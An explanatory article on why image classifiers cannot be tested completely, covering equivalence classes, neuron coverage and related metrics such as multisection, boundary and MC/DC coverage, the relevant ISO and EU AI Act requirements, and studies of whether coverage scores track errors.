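# Why test coverage of image classifiers cannot be complete, and what relative completeness measures claim instead

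## What it means for a test set to be complete

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the correct one. Testers must decide which inputs to use and when to stop, and completeness is one criterion for stopping. A test set is complete when it contains at least one test from every group of inputs that the program should treat alike. Engineers have used this idea for decades in ordinary software, including the software in cars. It is hard to apply to neural networks that classify images, such as those that tell a car's computer whether there is a vehicle ahead, because there are far too many kinds of image and nobody has a list of them. Much of the research on testing these networks therefore looks for a weaker standard that takes less work to meet.

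### Equivalence classes and coverage

Testing every input is impractical even for tiny programs. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers accepts 2^64 pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to check them all. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) observes that tests of realistic programs can rarely cover all valid inputs and their combinations.

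Testers divide the inputs into groups and sample from each. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, give the example of a car's braking system, whose inputs include the current speed, the state of the road and the visibility. They split speed into four ranges: 0 to 5 km/h, 5 to 30, 30 to 80, and 80 to 200. The tester tries one speed from each range, so a test at 35 km/h also stands for one at 72 km/h. Each range is an equivalence class, a set of inputs that the tester treats as interchangeable. The method relies on the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the result does not depend on which member of the class the tester picks.

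When there are several inputs, each combination of their ranges is an equivalence class. Car makers often use the classification tree method to list these combinations. Every input gets a node in a tree, with its ranges as branches, and each test takes exactly one branch from every node. Suppose the tester of the brake distinguishes three road states (dry, wet, icy) and two states of visibility (clear, foggy) alongside the four speed ranges. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 equivalence classes, which can be covered with 24 tests, one per class.

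Coverage is the number of items a test set has exercised divided by the number the tester wanted to exercise. If a tester divides the inputs into 24 equivalence classes and tests 18 of them, coverage is 75 percent. A complete test set has 100 percent coverage, with at least one test in every equivalence class of the stated division.

The word "stated" matters because the tester chooses how many classes there are to cover. Nothing about a brake requires four speed ranges. Similarly, Wiesbrock and Großmann first divide the height of a pedestrian into four ranges, but one could just as well split the range from 1.65 to 1.80 metres at 1.72, or use ten ranges in all. A tester could even put every speed into a single class, and then one test at any speed would make the test set complete. In principle the uniformity hypothesis settles how fine the classes must be, since a class is fine enough once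 all its members behave alike. But a tester can only find that out by testing more members, which is the work the classes were supposed to save.

A small example in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) shows how much the choice can change the score. The paper sorts six data points by three conditions. A condition is one property of the input, such as weather, with a short list of possible values. Each condition in the example has three values, which makes 27 combinations, and the six points fall into only three of them.

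- With all 27 combinations in the denominator, coverage is 3/27, or 11 percent.
- If an expert adds a rule that six of the combinations never occur, the denominator falls to 21 and coverage rises to 14 percent.
- If the expert instead decides that some values are more important and demands up to nine data points for certain combinations, the denominator grows to 75. Five of the six points now count, and coverage is 5/75, or just under 7 percent. (The paper prints this last value as 1/13, apparently a slip for 1/15.)

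The same test set can have different coverage figures depending on how the inputs are divided. A coverage figure is therefore almost useless unless the division is stated, and figures from different divisions cannot be compared.

### Image classifiers, and why the usual divisions fail

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a label. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) uses a running example in which the inputs are all the pixel values that a car's camera could produce, and the output is 1 if the function detects a vehicle in front and 0 if it does not. This set of inputs is much larger than the set of pairs of numbers above. Even for greyscale pictures of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10^1888 possible images, almost all of which look like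 static.

In current practice the function is usually a neural network. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −4 and a constant of 0.1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give a sum of 0.3, so the neuron passes on 0.3 and counts as "on". If the two inputs are swapped, the sum is −1.5, so the neuron passes on zero and counts as "off". A layer is a group of neurons that take their inputs from the layer before it. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, and the last one produces a score for each label. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them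 over a large number of labelled images until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels.

This way of building software takes away the two things that testers normally divide inputs by.

The written specification for a brake gives the speeds at which its behaviour should change, so a tester can use it to divide the inputs into classes. Nobody can write comparably full rules for recognising a pedestrian in a street scene, which is why engineers turned to learning from examples. Wiesbrock and Großmann compare the two kinds of system and write that conventional embedded software has extensive and detailed requirements, while machine-learned software has poor ones because its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, is open-ended. A tester can still sort images by weather or time of day, but these categories are an expert's guess about what might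 matter to the network, which may be sensitive to something else.

Marijan and Gotlieb raise a related problem, that machine-learned systems have no defined expected outputs to compare against. For image classifiers this seems less serious than it sounds, because a person can usually tell whether a picture has a car in it. The difficulty is paying people to label enough pictures.

Testers of image classifiers also cannot rely on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run. Code coverage is useful for ordinary software because a line that no test has run could contain any mistake. In a neural network, however, the lines of code repeat generic instructions to multiply, add and apply the activation function. A single image of anything would run nearly all of them and bring code coverage close to 100 percent, even in a network with random weights that recognises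 nothing. The difference between a good network and a useless one lies in the weights, which code coverage does not measure. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates above a threshold.

In machine learning, "test set" ordinarily means a batch of labelled images that the developers kept out of training and use to estimate accuracy, the share of images that the network gets right. Because accuracy is an average, a network could fail on all ten snowy images in a set of 10,000 and still score 99.9 percent. Wiesbrock and Großmann therefore want a test set to be complete, but also representative (its mix of scenes should match the mix on real streets) and large enough for statistics. A set can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a set with one image per equivalence class would be complete but, in most cases,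 not representative.

### Who asks for completeness

The demand for completeness comes mostly from safety engineering, and the car industry has documented it more than most industries. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, lists an analysis of equivalence classes among the ways to derive test cases and marks it as "highly recommended", as Cheng and colleagues reported in 2018. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 report on automated driving, also mentioned equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. Cheng and Yan complained that the report never defined the term mathematically and so offered none of the guarantees of the classical concept.

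Both documents now have successors or companions. In April 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) replaced ISO/TR 4804 with ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), which has an annex on artificial intelligence. ISO marked the new document for revision in December 2025. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in vehicles generally. It adapts ISO 26262 and a sister standard, ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken down. Its introduction states that, because applications vary so much and the technology moves so fast, it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on helping each manufacturer build a "project-specific assurance argument", a reasoned case, with evidence, that its particular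 system is safe enough, rather than setting a universal pass mark. In its abstract of the draft, ISO also promised "considerations related to data quality and completeness".

The most important legal text is Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification, which no developer could strictly have satisfied. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", all judged "in view of the intended purpose". Developers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article doesn't specify how to divide up the possible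 inputs or what percentage to cover, so it requires completeness without defining the total against which to measure it.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act also does not apply yet. After the July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Cars fall under product laws for which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 10 is not one of them. Its requirements reach cars indirectly, through the European Commission's *Article 109*. When the Commission writes detailed approval rules for vehicles with AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken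 into account", which is much weaker than an obligation to meet them.

### Impossible, unaffordable, uninformative

People who say that nobody can test an image classifier completely may mean any of three things, and arguments for one give little support to the others.

Full coverage is logically impossible when the list of items to cover contains something that no input can exercise. In the example with 27 combinations, an expert's rule excluded six. If a tester accepts the rule but still counts those six in the denominator, coverage can never exceed 21/27, or 78 percent, however many images the tester uses. Removing the impossible items from the list solves this, but it is hard to prove that they are impossible and not just rare.

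Running the classifier on all 10^1888 possible images is possible in principle, because the number is finite, and the obstacle is the amount of work. The same is true of running one test per equivalence class when experts divide images by many conditions at once. Cheng and Yan put the number of conditions at easily 50, and even with two values each, complete testing then takes at least 2^50 tests, about 1.1 quadrillion. They call this unrealistic "in most applications", and the qualifier is appropriate because feasibility is a matter of degree. With ten such conditions, complete testing takes 1,024 tests, which a small team could manage.

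A tester can also reach high coverage without learning much, as with the single photograph that runs nearly every line of code and the brake test with one speed class. Marijan and Gotlieb report that neuron coverage has the same weakness. They note that test sets that activate every neuron can be easy to find, and the network may still fail on trivial adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that it gives a wrong label. A score of 100 percent is misleading in these cases because it suggests that testing is finished.

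The same measure can even change category depending on the network's design. Aviation and automotive engineers use a strict form of code coverage called MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which requires tests to show that each condition in an if-then decision can change the outcome on its own. Cheng and colleagues judge that for neural networks full MC/DC is "either trivial (tanh) or intractable (ReLU)". Tanh is an activation function with a smooth curve, which involves no decision, so any test satisfies the measure. With ReLU, full MC/DC is intractable because every neuron contains a decision between on and off.

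## Neuron coverage: when 100 percent is easy and when it is out of reach

Neuron coverage dates from 2017, and stricter measures followed within a year. All of them record what the neurons do while the network processes the test images, but each reports the percentage covered from a different list of items. Depending on the list, a tester can reach 100 percent with a handful of images, with an enormous number, or not at all.

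### Neurons that turn on

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, gave the measure its formula. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of test images, out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on image x, and t for the threshold. Then

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

where |N| is the number of neurons in the network. (*DeepXplore* prints the formula with "for all x", apparently a slip, since coverage could then only fall as the tester added images.)

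With a threshold of 0, a ReLU neuron counts as on whenever its output is positive. Higher thresholds need a common scale because some layers produce larger numbers than others, so Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs for each image, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. A neuron is then "on" if its output is high compared with the others in its layer, and almost any image turns on at least one neuron per layer.

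Testers must also choose what to count as a neuron. Most image classifiers of that period consist largely of convolutional layers, in which a neuron slides one small set of weights across the picture and produces a grid of outputs, one for each position. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, a testing tool for self-driving cars, average the grid into one number and count the neuron as on if the result exceeds 0.2. If a neuron has nine outputs, and responds with 0.9 to a small object in one corner and with 0 to everything else, its average is 0.1, so it counts as off even though it has detected the object.

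These choices explain why some researchers call full neuron coverage trivial and others report that they never reached it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a network on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0, 800 images turned on every neuron, giving 100 percent coverage, even when all 800 showed the same digit. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) also note in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few images from the training data can be enough for full coverage.

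With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that ten random test images covered between 26 and 33 percent of the neurons in three small MNIST networks. In three large networks for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, ten random test images covered at most 1.5 percent. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in the three small networks.

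Pei and colleagues' tool can also create test images by altering an existing image step by step to raise the output of a neuron that is still off. Starting from nine MNIST images, it reached 100 percent in about seven seconds. On the ImageNet networks, it needed 35 starting images and about 45 seconds. But 100 percent was easier to reach because this experiment left out the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Pei and colleagues excluded these layers because some of their neurons "are very hard to activate".

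Usman and colleagues tested two small digit classifiers, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, with a threshold of 0. All 10,000 MNIST test images left 13 of 138 neurons uncovered in LeNet-4 and 10 of 258 in LeNet-5. (These counts follow from the published percentages if one leaves out the ten output neurons.) For LeNet-5, a tenth of the test set reached the final coverage, and the other 9,000 images turned on none of the ten missing neurons. Usman and colleagues suggest that a neuron may never turn on because the network does not need it, in which case a developer can remove it, or because the tests are inadequate.

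Some neurons cannot turn on for any input. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives the outputs of two other ReLU neurons, with weights −1 and −2 and a bias of −0.1. Its inputs are never negative, so its weighted sum is never above −0.1 and its output is always 0. If such a neuron is counted in the total, no test set can reach 100 percent coverage.

In the first layer, a short calculation can show whether a neuron is dead, meaning that no image can activate it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the highest sum a neuron can reach is its constant plus all its positive weights. In deeper layers, the same calculation can prove that a neuron is dead but not that it can be activated, because the input values that would activate it may never occur together.

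### Similar coverage as an equivalence class

Tian and colleagues introduced the link between neuron coverage and complete testing. To divide a car's possible inputs into equivalence classes, they assume that "all inputs that have similar neuron coverage are part of the same equivalence class", meaning that they expect the network to behave similarly on such inputs.

Taken literally, the assumption is too weak, because coverage is only a share. Two images can each turn on half of the neurons without having one active neuron in common. Pei and colleagues, in an experiment on a LeNet-5 with 268 neurons, happen to supply a good illustration. They compared 100 pairs of images that showed the same digit with 100 pairs that showed different digits:

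- In the same-digit pairs, an image turned on 84.1 neurons on average, and the two images shared 74.2 of them.
- In the different-digit pairs, an image turned on 83.6 neurons, and the two images shared 45.9.

The coverage is 31 percent in both cases, so grouping inputs by coverage would put a 4 and an 8 in the same equivalence class, even though the network is meant to tell them apart. The overlap in active neurons does distinguish them, which suggests that a usable equivalence class has to record which neurons are on and not just how many. Recording this activation pattern makes the number of classes extremely large.

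### Sections and boundaries

Before going that far, one can ask for more detail about each neuron separately. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, run the training images through the network and note the lowest and highest output of every neuron. They then divide the range between the two into k equal sections and ask the tests to hit each one:

k-multisection coverage = (sections hit, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

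Suppose a neuron's output ran from 0 to 2 in training and k is 4. The sections are then 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. Three test images with outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.7 hit two of the four sections, so this neuron's coverage is 50 percent.

An image gives each neuron one output, so it can hit at most one section per neuron. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out that almost all single tests therefore get the same score. Full coverage also takes at least k images, where k is the number of sections per neuron. Ma and colleagues set k to 10,000 for VGG-19, an ImageNet network in which they count 16,168 neurons, so there were about 162 million sections to cover. Their 5,000 test images could hit at most 5,000 of each neuron's 10,000 sections, so the highest possible score was 50 percent. The measured score was 13.5 percent.

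On the 10,000 MNIST test images, dividing each neuron's output range into k = 1,000 sections gave coverage of between 64 and 71 percent on three LeNet networks. If the outputs were spread evenly over the range, an average of ten images per section would have covered nearly all the sections. About a third were missed, so the outputs must bunch together and leave parts of the range almost empty. More images of the same kind would fill these parts only slowly.

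Boundary coverage asks for outputs outside the training range. Every neuron has two items on the list, one above its training maximum and one below its training minimum:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their maximum + neurons pushed below their minimum) / (2 × |N|)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper side and divides by |N|.

The training images score zero here by definition, and ordinary test images score little higher. If test and training images come from the same source, each of the 70,000 MNIST images is equally likely to produce a neuron's highest output. That output then has a one in seven chance of coming from the 10,000 test images, so about 14 percent of neurons should exceed their training maximum. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5 percent for LeNet-4 and 14.9 percent for LeNet-5. For these two networks, at least, the score reflects little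 more than the relative sizes of the test and training sets.

To get higher coverage, a tester has to use images that differ from the training data. Adversarial examples raised boundary coverage of the ImageNet network ResNet-50 from 4.1 percent to as much as 11.5 percent.

For ReLU neurons, half of the boundary coverage targets, the activations below the training minimum, are usually impossible to reach. A neuron that was off for at least one training image has a training minimum of 0, and a ReLU never outputs less than 0. If every neuron is like this, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50 percent. The measurements by Usman and colleagues are consistent with this. Their LeNet-5 scored 1.16 percent on the upper side alone and exactly half of that, 0.58 percent, on boundary coverage, so no neuron went below its minimum.

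Ma and colleagues also define top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test image. A neuron can turn on for every image and still remain uncovered, because at least k others in its layer are more active each time.

### One neuron that changes another

The measures described so far treat neurons separately, although a network computes by passing signals from layer to layer. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted MC/DC, a strict code coverage criterion used in aviation. They treat a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions, each of which must be able to change the decision. Each item to be covered is a pair of neurons in adjacent layers.

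Sign-sign coverage, the version closest to the original, uses two inputs to cover a pair of neurons. Both neurons must switch between on and off from one input to the other, while every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays as it was. Sun and colleagues give an example of a network that takes two numbers as input and has three neurons in its first hidden layer. On the input (0.1, 0), the three neurons have sums of 0.4, 0 and −0.1. On (0, −1), the sums are −1, 2 and −1. Only the first neuron switches, because they count a sum of exactly 0 as on. One neuron in the next layer also switches, as its sum falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair is covered.

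Three other versions replace one or both switches with a large change in value:

- Value-sign coverage: no neuron in the first layer switches, but their values change enough to switch the second neuron.
- Sign-value coverage: the first neuron switches alone, and the second changes its value substantially without switching.
- Value-value coverage: nothing switches, and both values change.

The developer decides how large a change has to be to count. In their MNIST experiments, Sun and colleagues required the second neuron's value to double for sign-value coverage and to grow fivefold for value-value coverage.

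For each version, coverage is the number of covered pairs divided by the number of all pairs. The number of pairs between two layers is the product of their sizes, so there are many more pairs than neurons. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which makes 152 neurons but 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between the hidden layers alone. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that has switched must have been on for one of the two inputs. One dead neuron in the middle layer of this network would make 130 pairs (67 + 63) impossible to cover.

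Sun and colleagues nevertheless reached between 86.7 and 100 percent sign-sign coverage on ten small MNIST networks by computing inputs for the purpose. Ordinary images would have covered much less, because two of them rarely differ in only one neuron of a layer. In the LeNet-5 experiment by Pei and colleagues, even two images of the same digit differed in about 20 neurons across the network.

These results are compatible with the verdict of Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka that full MC/DC is trivial for tanh and intractable for ReLU, because the two groups count different things. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, explain that a direct transfer of MC/DC may produce a number of branches that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. This happens when one treats each ReLU as an if-then decision and follows every combination of outcomes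 through the network. Sun and colleagues made MC/DC feasible by counting only pairs, whose number grows with the product of layer sizes.

### Measured levels

Usman and colleagues measured these criteria with one tool, DNNCov, on the standard test sets of five networks. Three are LeNet networks for MNIST. ResNet20 sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds of object. TinyTaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway, so it is not a classifier. The figures are percentages.

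| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| Multisection, k = 10 | 95.0 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| Multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2 | 54.3 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
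| MC/DC, sign-sign | 5.8 | 44.2 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| MC/DC, value-value | 100.0 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

The same test set can score from 0.9 to 100 percent on LeNet-1, depending on the row. Changing only the threshold lowers ResNet20's coverage from 100 to 14 percent, and nearly all of that drop happens between thresholds of 0.5, where coverage is still 99.2 percent, and 0.75. The threshold also changes how the networks rank. ResNet20 is tied for first at a threshold of 0 and last at 0.75, so a developer comparing networks by neuron coverage could get either result by choosing the threshold.

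Coverage figures are also hard to compare between research groups. Ma and colleagues reported boundary coverage of 43.3 percent for LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set, while Usman and colleagues reported 0.87 percent for a network of the same name on the same data. The two groups count different neurons (52 in one case and, judging by the percentages, 42 in the other) and presumably used networks with different weights. These differences hardly seem enough to explain a nearly fiftyfold gap. Details such as how each program computes the training range may matter more than the published definitions suggest.

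### Patterns that no image can produce

The strictest criterion uses the whole activation pattern. For every combination of on and off that its neurons can take, the tester needs an image that produces it:

pattern coverage = (patterns that at least one test image produces) / (number of patterns)

Sun and colleagues define a version over all hidden neurons, called safety coverage. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues use only a single layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to whole features of a scene, so each combination represents a kind of scenario. For a layer of 256 neurons, they count 2^256 combinations, or about 10^77. Each image produces only one combination, so the 1.4 million training images of ImageNet could cover at most one part in 10^70 of the total, even if no two produced the same one.

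In large networks, nearly every image seems to produce a different pattern. Ma and colleagues recorded a much coarser pattern, consisting of only the most active neuron in each layer, for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They found 4,999 different patterns in VGG-19 and the same number in ResNet-50. (They got 4,999 again when they recorded the top two or three neurons, so two of the photographs may have been identical.) Treating each pattern as an equivalence class saves the tester no work when each class holds a single photograph. In LeNet-1, by contrast, 10,000 digits produced only 76 of these coarse patterns.

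The sheer number makes full pattern coverage unaffordable. It can also be logically impossible, and the smallest case needs only three neurons. Imagine a camera with two pixels, whose brightness values x and y run from 0 to 1, and three ReLU neurons that read them:

- Neuron A is on when x is above 0.3.
- Neuron B is on when y is above 0.3.
- Neuron C is on when x + y is above 1.

Three neurons have 2^3 = 8 possible on/off patterns, but the one with only C on never occurs. If A and B are both off, x + y is at most 0.6, so C must be off too. The other seven all occur. For example, (0.9, 0.2) turns on A and C but not B.

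Whatever their weights, three neurons with the same two inputs can produce at most 7 of the 8 on/off patterns. Each neuron divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, with "on" on one side and "off" on the other. Two lines cut the plane into at most four regions. A third line crosses each of the other two at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most three pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. That makes at most 4 + 3 = 7 regions. All the points in a region share one pattern, so coverage measured against all 8 patterns cannot exceed 87.5 percent.

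In general, a layer of m neurons that reads n inputs can produce at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

patterns, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For three neurons and two inputs this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Now take a layer of 256 neurons that reads a layer of 64. At most about 2^204 of its 2^256 patterns can occur, which is one in four quadrillion. Almost the entire denominator consists of impossible items.

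However, the bound doesn't rule out any patterns when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum is then exactly 2^m. This is true of a first layer of 256 neurons that reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Counting alone therefore doesn't show that full pattern coverage is impossible for every image classifier.

The maximum number of activation patterns grows exponentially with depth, but actual networks stay far below it. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that a network with random weights has, on average, roughly no more patterns than the number of its neurons raised to the power of the number of its inputs, whatever its depth. In their experiments, the count remained of that order during training. For a network with two inputs and 100 neurons, the limit is about 10,000 patterns out of 2^100.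 With 784 inputs, the limit is far above 2^100 and therefore of no use to a tester.

A tester can check whether an image could produce a given complete pattern, but there are too many patterns to check one by one and remove the impossible ones from the denominator. Once the pattern fixes which neurons are on, a ReLU network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers, so every neuron's sum is a linear function of the pixels. The pattern then becomes a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard method for such lists, either finds an image that satisfies them or proves that none exists. Sun and colleagues used this method to construct their tests, and on networks with a few hundred neurons a typical run took between half a second and a second on a laptop. At one second per pattern, checking 2^256 patterns would take about 10^77 seconds.

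It can also be hard to find out whether any image turns on a single neuron deep in the network, because the earlier neurons may be on or off in any combination. Practical methods can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case every known method has to work through a number of combinations that grows exponentially. Sun and colleagues cite a proof that full pattern coverage is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A tester stuck at 96 percent may therefore have no practical way to tell whether the remaining 4 percent is impossible to cover or just rare. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only for the combinations within each pair or triple of neurons.

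### What "on" means in a vision transformer

Most of this work assumes ReLU, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and repeatedly compare them. Their usual activation function is the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which multiplies a neuron's sum s by the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below s. A sum of 1 becomes 0.84, −0.75 becomes −0.17, and −3 becomes −0.004.

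With GELU, a neuron's output has the same sign as its weighted sum, so a tester can still call the neuron on when its output is positive. The number of patterns for a single layer is also the same as with ReLU. But a neuron that is off can still pass on a nonzero value, such as −0.17 for a sum of −0.75. Two images with the same activation pattern therefore no longer go through the same linear calculation, and linear programming cannot decide exactly which patterns are possible. Some larger models use a gated unit, which multiplies two signals. Its output can be positive when both signals are negative, so the sign is weak evidence of whether the unit has detected anything.

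Coverage also depends on how the tester counts outputs. A common mid-sized vision transformer has 36,864 of these neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 blocks. It applies each neuron separately to 196 squares and one summary position, which gives about 7.3 million outputs per image. If one positive output covers a neuron, each image has 197 chances to cover it, and coverage at a threshold of 0 should come close to 100 percent almost at once. If the tester averages over the positions, as Tian and colleagues do with their grids, a neuron that responds strongly to one small object may never count as covered.

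## Whether a higher neuron coverage score means better testing

A partial coverage score can help a tester in two ways, by showing what is still untested and by comparing test sets. In ordinary software, a score of 80 percent comes with a list of the lines that no test has run, and a developer can write tests for them. For a neural network, the list contains neurons, and a developer usually has no idea what kind of image would activate a given neuron, or whether any image would. The score is still useful for comparison if test sets that score 70 percent are better than test sets that score 60 percent, even though nobody reaches 100.

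The first papers on neuron coverage assumed that a higher score means better testing, and their main evidence was that adversarial examples raise the score. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) gave an early reason to doubt this assumption. Two corner-case images (unusual inputs that expose errors) brought the small digit classifier LeNet-1 to 100 percent neuron coverage, even though many more such images remained to be found.

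Several groups tested the assumption properly between 2020 and 2022. Their experiments are now dated, because most of the networks were convolutional, many were small, and researchers have proposed new measures since then. But the later arguments are hard to follow without knowing about these experiments.

### More images raise coverage whatever they show

Once an image has activated a neuron, that neuron stays covered, so a tester can raise coverage just by adding images. The classifier also makes more errors on a larger test set. If a study compares test sets of different sizes, coverage and the number of errors will therefore rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

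Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, measured k-multisection coverage on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. A set of 5,000 test photographs covered 58.5 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.8 percent, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5 percent. The increase from the adversarial examples is therefore not evidence that coverage detects them.

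Chen and colleagues therefore compared only test sets of the same size in their main experiment. They used nine networks: six image classifiers (for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), two networks that steer a car from camera images, and one that recognises spoken words. They drew 500 test sets for each combination of network, type of adversarial attack and size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They also drew 500 sets of ordinary inputs for each network and size. In total there were 57,000 test sets, and the computation took more than six months.

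They then ranked the 500 sets in each group twice, once by coverage and once by the share of adversarial inputs. For the sets of ordinary inputs, they based the second ranking on the share that the network got wrong. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call anything below 0.4 weak.

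The table gives the lowest and highest correlations for test sets of 1,000 inputs.

| Measure | Mixed sets, share of adversarial inputs | Ordinary inputs only, share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | −0.86 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Top-k neuron coverage, k = 3 | −0.98 to 0.53 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| Multisection, k = 1,000 | −0.99 to 0.58 | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.67 to 0.79 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
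| Strong neuron activation coverage | −0.65 to 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.16 |

On the mixed sets, plain neuron coverage never had more than a weak positive correlation with the number of altered images. Multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in one of 29 combinations of network and attack, and a negative correlation in 13. For one of the steering networks its correlation was −0.99, so a tester who picked the set with higher coverage would almost always have picked the one with fewer altered images. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds their maximum in training, was the best of the five measures, with a moderate or stronger positive correlation in 5 of the 29 combinations.

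### Adversarial images and ordinary ones

The right-hand column of the table matters more for a car, because most of the images its camera captures have not been tampered with. No correlation in that column is above 0.20, and most are not statistically significant. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from other studies, which found that coverage was positively correlated with errors when the test sets contained adversarial examples, but found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images in natural test sets.

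Chen and colleagues say the correlations are low because networks make few errors on ordinary inputs, which leaves the test sets hard to tell apart. This is plausible for their MNIST network, which gets about 13 digits in 1,000 wrong, but less convincing for their VGG-19, which misclassifies about 35 percent of ImageNet photographs and still shows no correlation above 0.19. For all nine networks, the sets of ordinary inputs were random draws from the same collection, so they differed only by chance. A tester who deliberately builds a varied set might therefore see a larger effect.

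Neuron coverage can track one type of adversarial example much more closely than another. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a fixed step in whichever direction increases the network's error, while most newer attacks search for the smallest change that works. For the CIFAR-10 network ResNet-20, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of FGSM images but only 0.14 with the share of images from Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which makes smaller changes. Both attacks are meant to cause errors and differ mainly in how far the images end up from the originals, so coverage seems to mostly reflect how unusual an image is, not whether the network gets it wrong.

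In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. They used the modified attacks to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two steering networks. They measured success by the share of altered images that fooled the network.

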